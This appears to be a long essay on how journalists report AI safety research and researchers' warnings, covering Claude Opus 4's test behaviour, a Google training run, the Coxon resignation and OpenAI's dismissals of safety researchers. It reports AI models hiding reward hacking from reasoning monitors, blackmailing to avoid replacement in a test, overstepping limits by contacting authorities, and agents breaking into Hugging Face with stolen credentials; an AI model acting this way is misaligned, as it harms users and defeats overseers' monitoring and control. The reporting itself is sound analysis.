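VentureBeat's article was much better than its headline, because it quoted the system card's conditions at length and included Bowman's later explanation. But other outlets then worked from VentureBeat and dropped more of the conditions. Wccftech kept "seriously immoral" in its headline but told readers that the model could report users "if any immoral act is detected". ForkLog repeated the text of Bowman's post even though it knew he had deleted it, and cited VentureBeat for the claim that the model can notify authorities if it detects a violation.

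Bowman wrote that he had deleted the post because "it was being pulled out of context". In the new version he described an "unusual but not super exotic" style of prompting, unlimited access to tools, and a user doing something "egregiously evil", such as marketing a drug based on faked data. He added that this wasn't a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage".

Bowman could have fitted the main condition into his first post. The programmer Simon Willison did so in one sentence on his blog, warning that people who tell Opus 4 to take initiative and then "behave atrociously" can expect it to "actively snitch" on them. Willison's sentence has 19 words and Bowman's original had 42, so lack of space isn't a good explanation for the omission. More likely, Bowman had worked on these tests for so long that he took the setting for granted.

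| Version | How bad the wrongdoing is | Model told to act boldly | Model given powerful tools | Only in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | "Egregious" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bowman's first post | "Egregiously immoral" | Missing | Mentioned, but not as a condition | Missing |
| Bowman's replacement | "Egregiously evil" | Only as "this kind of" prompting | Yes | Yes, in his added explanation |
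| VentureBeat's first headline | "Immoral" | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Willison's sentence | "Atrociously" | Yes | Missing | Missing |

The replacement post referred to "this kind of" prompting, which makes sense only to someone who has read the rest of the thread, so a reporter who copied that post alone would lose the condition again. Bowman was also a little too reassuring when he called the instructions "very unusual"; elsewhere he called the prompting "not super exotic." A company that builds its own assistant on Claude might well connect it to email and tell it to act boldly, and Anthropic would hardly have warned customers about such instructions if it expected nobody to write them. People who only chatted with Claude had nothing to worry about, but some of the angry developers had a valid concern.

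When VentureBeat asked Anthropic about the conditions, a spokesperson referred the publication to the system card, which contained the answer but is 120 pages long.

Bowman gave a fuller answer in an interview with WIRED the following week. He said ordinary users wouldn't run into the behaviour. Developers who build their own applications on the model could, but only if they gave it unusual instructions and connected it to outside tools. The wrongdoing in the tests was also extreme, such as a chemical plant knowingly letting a toxic leak make thousands of people ill to avoid a small financial loss. He said Anthropic hadn't designed the behaviour and wasn't happy about it, because he didn't trust Claude to know enough about a situation to make such a judgement.

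The interview restored nearly everything the post had left out. By then the story was almost a week old, and presumably many people who had seen the word "snitch" never read the interview.

Some of the coverage also lacked a comparison with other models, which nobody had made yet. One angry user wrote that the episode made him root for OpenAI. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* describes an experiment in which Willison gave various models evidence of fraud and an email tool, and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it. Anthropic got the bad press because it had looked for the behaviour and published what it found.

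### What happened when Google penalised a model's reasoning

Bowman's finding was simple enough to summarize well in one sentence. Other findings are harder to shorten because their most striking number gives the wrong impression.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it to catch reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so the broken program passes. If it writes "I'll just change the test" in its reasoning, a person or a monitoring program can catch it.

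In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) used the accident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

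During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

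A reporter might want one sentence about this from a researcher. Here are three that she could plausibly end up with.

1. "Google cut cheating by its AI by 61%."
2. "Google's AI now hides more than a third of its cheating."
3. "If you punish an AI for thinking about cheating, it learns to cheat in secret."

The first gets the result backwards. The model wrote about cheating less, but it seems to have cheated more.

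The second gives the right number but misapplies it. The number came from a small training run that wasn't part of any model Google released, so it is weak evidence of what "Google's AI" does "now". A hurried reader might also think the model cheated on a third of its tasks, but 36.4% is a share of the hacks. "Hides" suggests an intention, when the model may simply have stopped writing the kind of words that lost it points.

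The third quote is the best, and it is what most safety researchers would want the public to know, but it generalizes from one small run. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar effect in 2025, which is further evidence for the general claim. A reader of the quote still wouldn't know how much evidence there was or what kind of model it came from.

The 61% fall is measured in words rather than shortcuts, so even a careful summary can go wrong by saying that openly discussed shortcuts fell by that much. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and mentioned 89 of them. If shortcuts rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end and leave 36.4% of those, or about 46, unmentioned. Openly discussed shortcuts would then have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. This calculation is rough because the 26% measures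 signs of hacking rather than hacks themselves, but it shows how much the result depends on what Google counted.

A researcher could instead say, "In one small experiment, a model under pressure not to write about shortcuts wrote about them less but didn't take fewer of them." That seems accurate, but it has no number and no villain, so an editor short of space would probably cut it before any of the other three.

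News about reward hacking is likely to keep having this problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), published on the technology site TechRadar on 6 December 2026, covered a report on the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the full headline, the report claims that these models are "far less likely to cheat" on complex tasks. The article's social media description is "The end of reward hacking?" After Google's accident, a reporter who hears that cheating has fallen should ask whether the testers counted the cheating or only the mentions of it.

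### How often scientists are misquoted

Lost detail made AI look more frightening in the Bowman episode, but it can also make AI look tamer. In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) ask why established news outlets don't normally convey researchers' disputes about AI. They describe coverage that often stresses the technology's benefits and economic potential over its growing downsides, and call the result a "cold controversy". Their study is about AI coverage in general and doesn't show how individual findings lose their conditions, but it is a reason not to blame every such loss on a taste for scary stories.

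Researchers in other fields worry a lot about being misquoted, but most have better experiences than they fear. In *Interactions with the Mass Media*, Peters, Brossard and colleagues (2008) surveyed 1,354 biomedical researchers in France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. About nine in ten considered the risk of incorrect quotation an important concern, yet 57% were mostly pleased with their latest media appearance and only 6% were mostly dissatisfied.

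Researchers may be glad that a story appeared even when they notice mistakes in it, including misquotations. Maier (2005), in *Accuracy Matters*, asked people who had been sources for local stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and they found errors in 61% of them. Misquotation was among the more common errors. Most of these sources were not scientists, and some may have misremembered what they said, but the figure suggests that the worry about being misquoted has some basis.

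Neither survey covers AI, and neither quite fits Bowman's case, because he dropped the condition himself and the press printed his words exactly as he had written them. Research on health news suggests that sources often do this. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed. When a press release claimed that one thing caused another but the study had found only a correlation, 81% of the resulting stories made the same kind of claim, compared with 18% when the press release had been more careful.

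The study was observational, and the same findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. But a gap that large makes it hard to blame reporters for most of the exaggeration. It also means that safety researchers have more influence over their coverage than many seem to think, at least when they write the first public description of a result.

### Whether caveats cost trust

Some researchers leave out caveats because they expect the public to trust them less if they sound unsure. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of their uncertainty. They noticed the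 uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from uncertainty expressed in words rather than numbers, so "between 20 and 30" is safer than "there is some doubt about this".

Caveats may even increase readers' trust. Jensen (2008), in *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research*, gave 601 people news stories about cancer studies and varied whether the stories mentioned the studies' limitations. Readers found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when the stories included the limitations, particularly when the scientists who had done the work pointed them out.

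On this evidence, Bowman would have lost little trust by adding "in tests where we told it to act boldly". The evidence is weaker for personal forecasts, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction, because a range around a measured quantity differs from a guess about the future. The experiments measured trust among people who had read the caveat, so they don't show whether an editor would have kept it.

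### Reporters who kept the conditions

Many who wrote about Opus 4 did get the finding right. The consumer technology site BGR quoted the conditions from the system card the same week and told its readers that Claude wouldn't simply report them to the police. The Decoder kept the fictional drug company in its account. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, written for people who handle corporate wrongdoing, explained that Claude had never reported any real misconduct and that the tests had given it permissions the standard version doesn't have.

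All of them relied on the system card, and none needed an interview to get the conditions right. A clear document helps accuracy, but it also means reporters can do without the researchers who want to be quoted. WIRED is a better example for those researchers. Its reporter went back to the person who had run into trouble and let him explain at length, and the magazine wrote in its headline that the model "sometimes" tries to snitch, where others had written "will".

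BGR, Willison and VentureBeat all quoted the passage that describes the behaviour as occurring "in narrow contexts". Even these good accounts missed the sentence elsewhere in the card about subtler instructions producing similar actions. That sentence would have been useful to any company setting up its own assistant.

A backlash like this one could also make labs publish less. Five days after the launch, a columnist at Fortune (2025) defended Anthropic's disclosures, which others had called scary, as transparent and asked whether the reaction would discourage other companies from being as open. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, agreed that the behaviour was bad but praised Anthropic for reporting it in such detail. Google's account of its training accident, 17 months later, is a small sign that labs still publish embarrassing results, although a reporter would have had to read more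 than 90 pages of the report to reach it.

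## Anthropic researchers speak out, September 2026

Sam Bowman's post about Claude upset software developers for about a week in May 2025. In September 2026, a post by another Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, drew a far bigger reaction, and several safety researchers joined in under their own names. That week in September was a large exception if the press rarely quotes working safety researchers.

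### From 8 to 15 September

Coxon announced his resignation on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, US Eastern time. It was already Wednesday in London, so accounts differ on the date. *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces the post with a time stamp of 12:04 a.m. on the 9th.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many OpenAI staff hadn't taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic staff had but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to be careful. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quoted more of the thread than most outlets, including his view that this was a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its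 internal messaging system).

He also wrote that, among his colleagues, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied the same evening that "Jacob is correct here". In the same post, he put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also wrote that he believed the company was trying its best, but that it was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, also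 a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

On Wednesday Coxon gave interviews to Axios and CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already promoting a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, about a day after Hubinger's post, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones wrote to the heads of the UN and the OECD, among others, to ask for a treaty. The radio station Gaydio reported that his letter cited Hubinger's comments.

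Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels then announced that they had left Google DeepMind. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) covered a warning on Monday 14 September that time to prevent this could be running out. The next day, Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported that Engels thought AI might do such harm within five years. According to a profile by the training programme MATS, he had worked on the lab's AGI safety team, where his subjects included stress-testing alignment methods. Both headlines name the company but not the researcher, presumably because few readers would know the name.

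### What Hubinger and Coxon did for a living

Reports described Hubinger's job in at least seven ways. VandeHei and Allen called him the "alignment-science lead", and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called him the head of alignment. The journalist Yashar Ali (2026) gave his title as "Head of Alignment Stress-Testing". The BBC called him a "top safety researcher", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described him as a serving executive, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described him as a current employee. *Shut It Down*, from the South African news site Briefly, wrongly described him as a former employee.

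Most outlets that give a formal title say he leads the Alignment Science team. The stress-testing title probably comes from an earlier job at the company. "Head of alignment" is a broader title, which suggests that he is in charge of all of Anthropic's alignment work. He is a manager, but he manages technical safety research, so he counts as a working safety researcher. If Stanciuc's description were right, the best-known example of a working researcher in the news would instead be another executive.

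Coxon's job matters more. He got the most attention of anyone that week, but he wasn't a safety researcher. He researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, correctly described his work as research into how to train AI models, but a reader who saw only "Anthropic researcher quits over safety" could easily assume that he worked on safety.

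### Why so many people saw it

By about 12 September, X had counted 167 million views of the first post by Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's safety culture in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about 1 million in two days. Leike and Sharma were both safety researchers, and Leike had led a large team.

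These figures count how often X displayed a post, so one person can account for several views. The Associated Press nonetheless reported that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". The number of readers is unknown but must be lower.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll 64% said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing. Forlini puts more weight on the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, because the incident gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

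Lichtenberg also says it may have been mostly luck. In an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and something trivial can start it, such as which accounts shared a post first. If it was mostly luck, the 167 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

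The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told safety campaigners and asked them to spread the news, which would be normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert doesn't think anyone planned the scale of the reaction, and that seems right, since people often arrange exclusives and almost never get a reaction like this.

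Hubinger's reply is the other obvious difference from the earlier resignations. A company can describe someone who leaves as disappointed or badly informed, but that is much harder when the head of its alignment research publicly says they are right. There is no way to tell how many of the views the reply accounts for, but it does explain why the story lasted, because it gave reporters something new to write about on Wednesday morning.

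### Blunder or marketing

VandeHei and Allen give a fuller version of the theory that Hubinger's post was marketing, in which the labs exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that only the largest companies could handle. The Associated Press reporter Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) also mentions sceptics who think such warnings make the products seem all-powerful.

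Coxon had expected this and wrote in his thread that it was "not a marketing stunt". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The headline said he "gave up his equity", and Forlini wrote that he gave up his shares, but those shares had not yet vested, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity he already owned. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, so his finances are good evidence that he wasn't promoting Anthropic but weaker evidence that he wasn't promoting the AI industry as a whole.

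The theory that Anthropic arranged the warning fits Hubinger's post even less well. Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped for a valuation approaching $2 trillion, possibly as early as mid-October. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* expected the episode to complicate the sale. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), the site's business journalists wondered how the lawyers would word the section on risks. If Anthropic had planned a campaign, it would also have had a statement ready, but it didn't immediately answer either the Associated Press or the reporters whose story ran in the *Inquirer*. The company may still benefit from its reputation for taking danger seriously, but that doesn't mean it arranged this post.

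Whether the post was a communications blunder, as others thought, depends on Hubinger's aim. It was a bad way to protect the share price but an unusually effective way to tell the public what he believes. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, published by the marketing site ContentGrip, takes the company's side. It advises other companies that a critic who leaves is a manageable risk, but that colleagues who back the critic can be a bigger problem and are worth preparing for. If press offices follow this advice, it will presumably be harder for other researchers to speak out as Hubinger did.

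### Anthropic's reply and the share sale

When Anthropic did answer, it defended its record without disputing what Hubinger had said. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks". The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development. It also wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models.

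Anthropic could hardly have called Hubinger's estimate absurd, since Amodei's own estimate of the odds of disaster was higher. It might have said that Hubinger spoke only for himself, a disclaimer Marks had put in his own thread. Hubinger wrote "I personally" before his estimate but "we" before the claim about what people at Anthropic believe, and The Information's summary turned this into a warning that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans.

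There is no sign that Anthropic punished Hubinger, Marks or Benton, though outsiders wouldn't see quieter consequences such as a lost promotion or an angry meeting. The lack of visible punishment still matters, because an employee deciding whether to post will look at what happened to the last person who did.

One might have expected Anthropic's planned share sale to keep everyone quiet. On 1 June, the company announced that it had confidentially submitted draft registration papers to the SEC. The announcement kept to the form that the rules allow, citing the rule by number and stating that it was not an offer to sell securities (Anthropic, 2026). A company may not offer shares to the public before it has filed such papers openly, and regulators can treat publicity that builds interest in the shares as an offer. Lawyers therefore tell companies to say little during this "quiet period". *The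 IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a post on the personal finance blog Financial Samurai, put Anthropic in the strictest phase of it at the start of September.

The rules exist to stop companies from talking up their shares. A warning that the company's product might kill everyone is unlikely to do that, and an employee writing for himself isn't clearly speaking for the company anyway. Anthropic may still have told its staff to be careful, as many companies do before a share sale. No such instruction has become public, and if there was one, it didn't stop several people from posting. The law also requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so trying to silence an employee who had just described one would have looked terrible during a share sale.

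### People who rejected the warning

A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). President Trump had told reporters the Friday before that "whoever wins with AI wins". He wasn't replying to Coxon, but the remark shows how little interest the White House had in slowing down.

Lambert gave the most detailed technical objection. Hubinger's fear depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build better ones still, until people can't follow or control the process. Lambert expected much smaller gains than people at the labs did. He thought AI was superhuman at mathematics and programming but seriously limited in intuition and creativity, so it would speed up some parts of research and get stuck on others. People would also still have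 to decide how a lab uses its money and computing power. He thought the probability of complete extinction was so low that it "isn't worth discussing", though he took cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and believed that Coxon was sincere.

Lambert also thinks many lab employees are out of touch because they spend their days among people who agree with them, with what he calls a "religious energy". This is a fair reason to discount Hubinger's number and Marks's remark about senior staff, who have usually been in that environment longest. But Lambert admits that these people have repeatedly forecast AI's abilities better than he did. One of his readers objected that the Hugging Face break-in had already shown a loss of control without any recursive self-improvement.

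The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport called the rhetoric "deranged". He argued that Hubinger was really talking about an ordinary computer program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the answer blindly, and repeats. This description usefully removes the mystery, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. A program that blindly carries out a model's instructions isn't obviously safe, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were presumably running in a loop of this kind.

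Security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* took a middle position, that incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Hubinger might well agree about the present. He wrote on X that "the risk from present models is low" and that his concern was superintelligence. City AM and the BBC included this qualification, but many other accounts of the 10% figure left it out. Nolan also cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI.

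### The complaint that Coxon had no evidence

Several journalists were annoyed with Coxon for a different reason. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails and examples of managers ignoring warning signs. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing that wasn't public.

They were right that he gave the public little to check, though publishing confidential emails would have been much riskier for him than giving an opinion.

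It is also possible that he had no such evidence. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because in his view a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". A forecast like this can be reasonable without evidence of past wrongdoing. His most concrete point was that the models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "a daily fact of working with these AIs". Safety researchers study closely related questions, so a reporter could have asked one of them about it.

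Forlini saw one advantage in the vagueness, which was that if Coxon could speak without proof, other researchers might feel able to say that they were uncomfortable too. Something like this did happen, but each additional statement is weaker evidence, because people who formed the same forecast in the same office are not independent sources.

The day's most checkable safety news came from the *Financial Times*, which reported that Anthropic had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its latest model before release. Gaydio and City AM mentioned this in their stories after the extinction warning.

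### Counting the people in one story

Axios' story about the extinction debate, published the same week, names seven people. The table groups them by the job they had at the time.

| Person | Role | How the story uses them | Where the words or number came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Former employee who had trained models | Quoted | His post |
| Evan Hubinger | Working safety researcher | Quoted | His post |
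| Geoffrey Hinton | Celebrated scientist | Paraphrased | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | Executive | Paraphrased | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | Executive | Quoted | Interview with Axios the year before |
| Paul Christiano | New OpenAI board member, formerly head of alignment there | Quoted | Something he "wrote", apparently on X |
| Bernie Sanders | Politician | Quoted, two words | Not stated |

One of the seven is a working safety researcher. Christiano could count as a second, since he spent most of his career on alignment and had just joined OpenAI's safety committee, but he joined as a board member. At least three of the five people quoted were quoted from their own writing. Only Amodei's quote clearly came from an interview, which was a year old. Axios had interviewed Coxon that Wednesday for another story but used only his post in this one.

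The story takes several sentences to explain that a figure like 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, while most people would never board a plane with those odds. This is a good point, but the story attributes it to nobody. Hubinger could have said how he arrived at his number and how sure he was of it, but the story doesn't indicate that anyone asked him. It also leaves out his remark that present models pose little risk.

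Four other reports from 9 September vary quite a lot in whom they name. The *Inquirer*'s names eight people, including Trump, Sam Altman and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Hubinger is the only working safety researcher among them. Nolan's names four people, and VandeHei and Allen's names four besides journalists. Both name Hubinger and Marks. The first Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), names only Coxon, who hadn't answered Huamani's messages.

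The five stories name people 24 times, and 6 of those mentions are of working safety researchers. The stories were about what such researchers had said, so a quarter is less remarkable here than it would be in AI news generally. All six mentions are of the same two men, and none of the stories shows that a reporter interviewed either of them.

Other outlets covered the story without interviewing the researchers themselves. PBS News Hour interviewed a reporter from *The Wall Street Journal*. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), a story on the technology site eWeek, repeated what Coxon had told WIRED. The news site Zeteo collected posts by nine people from the labs, six of whom still worked at one, and added a sarcastic comment to each. Three of the six are identified only as "Technical Staff", a title that Anthropic and OpenAI give to people doing very different jobs, so readers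 would have to look them up to find out whether they are safety researchers.

### What the episode does to the claim

Working safety researchers can become worldwide news, so the press has no fixed objection to quoting them. Reporters quoted Hubinger even though he wasn't famous and his argument was old. Editors wanted a current employee who would make that argument under their own name, and until that week they had seldom had one.

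Hubinger and Marks, both safety researchers, were quoted without quitting, though Coxon's resignation gave them the occasion. Their posts answered Coxon's, and reporters probably would not have noticed them otherwise. Coxon, Chughtai and Engels were quoted when they quit, but Coxon was not a safety researcher.

On a forum, one lab researcher has explained the reluctance to make such statements. A statement seemed likely either to go unnoticed and do no good, or to be noticed by colleagues too, who might resent the trouble and listen to the researcher less. Coxon's post changed this for a few days, because anyone who backed him was sure of an audience and, with several people posting at once, no one person would take all the blame. Even so, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who was on Zeteo's list, wrote about whether his post would get him "into (more) trouble".

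Nearly all of this happened on X. Stanciuc described Hubinger's statement as on the record and unprompted, so it bypassed the press office, which would still have had a say over any interview.

The posts also changed why the researchers were in the news. Hubinger studies whether alignment methods work, but hardly any of the coverage mentioned his results. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". This summarizes the state of his field, but most outlets quoted his line about senior staff instead.

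By comparison, a researcher's frank remark from six months earlier about their team's own work was published without a name. Anthropic had run a test in which its model, playing an assistant at an imaginary company, resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. A member of the alignment science team, which Hubinger leads, told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something "visceral enough to land with people" to show policymakers. Willison (2026) copied the remark onto his blog in March.

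Reporters also knew far more researchers than they named. VandeHei and Allen wrote that Axios had been talking with "dozens of people" inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, and that these people sounded increasingly frightened. Their story gave only a general impression of those conversations, in one sentence. This supports Coxon's claim that people at the labs are more worried in private than in print, although the two journalists admitted that such warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Reporters are also less cut off from the people doing the work than the shortage of names in AI news suggests.

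### October and November

It is hard to tell whether any of this changed whom reporters quote. Nobody seems to have published a count of sources in AI news for the two months that followed, and a handful of stories is too few to show a change.

The few later stories that are easy to compare look much like those from before September. Google's training accident was news about safety research itself, but it became public in October through the company's own report. *The Washington Post*'s 3 November story about contracts at Google DeepMind relied on two current employees who withheld their names. Sofia Liguori gave hers after she had resigned. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also spoke under their own names, when doing so no longer put their jobs there at risk.

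## OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026

By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, all three had also posted about the dangers of AI under their own names. Balesni wrote on 10 September that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang warned about speeding towards recursive self-improvement.

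Tech Times UK collected these posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) the day after the news broke, but knew of no reporting that linked them to the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The argument since then has mostly been about the researchers' contact with outside safety organisations.

### The first week

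*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was or who had received it. The *Journal* reported that the case involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. CBS News attributed the claim to OpenAI in its headline, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), but the three don't seem to have given their own account until a week later.

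On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the accusations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they also posted online. OpenAI replied on X the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three wrote that they hadn't told the media about their dismissals and would much rather have avoided the attention. None answered interview requests for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so NPR quoted their letter and posts. They no longer needed the press office's permission, but they are presumably still bound by confidentiality. People in a dispute with a former employer are also usually careful, and a letter let the three check every word.

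### Contact with METR

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that can work on a task for a long time without supervision) broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials to get information that their task required. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August.

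Korbak and Balesni both worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Someone in that job has to share information that isn't public. METR might ask what instructions the agents had, or when the company's monitoring software first raised an alarm. The answers are in records that could also reveal how OpenAI trains its models, so the contact has to decide what to share and how.

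Korbak and colleagues wrote that the incident had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". They said Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies "as they then stood". He could still have broken a rule while doing the job OpenAI had given him, especially if the rule was only a few weeks old.

### Cross-company work on monitoring

Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models open to monitoring. Researchers can catch misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning only while the model reasons in words people can follow. In July 2025 the three had contributed to a cross-industry position paper that called this opportunity "fragile".

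A company might get a better model by having it do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. If one company gained an advantage that way, the others would be tempted to copy it, so each would want to know what the others were doing before it promised anything. Somebody at each company therefore has to discuss the subject with competitors without revealing its designs. According to the letter, Balesni did this in coordination with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

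On 1 September, The Information had published an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it raised. The three denied being the source and pointed out that the article had undermined their own negotiations. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of leaking to the press. But Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property.

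Wang's case seems to have had little to do with either project. She had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, described her as a program manager, so a strict count of safety researchers might exclude her, although most headlines included her.

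### The two accounts

The table shows what each side had said by 9 October.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | The three broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext |
| Safety and speaking out | Not the reason | Balesni: they put safety above the company's near-term interests |
| Korbak | No details, but the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI objected to how he did it without giving examples |
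| Balesni | No details | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Wang | No details | She opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI is still committed to them | The dismissals may become an excuse to end the work with METR |

Much of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he may have done it in a way that broke a rule. The accounts of Wang's dismissal are harder to reconcile. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Dismissing her for that alone would be very harsh, so either OpenAI had something else against her or it was looking for a reason to dismiss her.

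OpenAI hasn't published its findings or described the information concerned. Some of this is reasonable, because describing a secret in detail would spread it further, and employers seldom publish the evidence behind a dismissal. Neither reason applies to the rules themselves. The researchers haven't published the messages at issue either. Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, so he may have no document to show.

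Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah emphasize the timing of the dismissals in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). On 12 September, Sam Altman said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, including the man who had dealt with METR.

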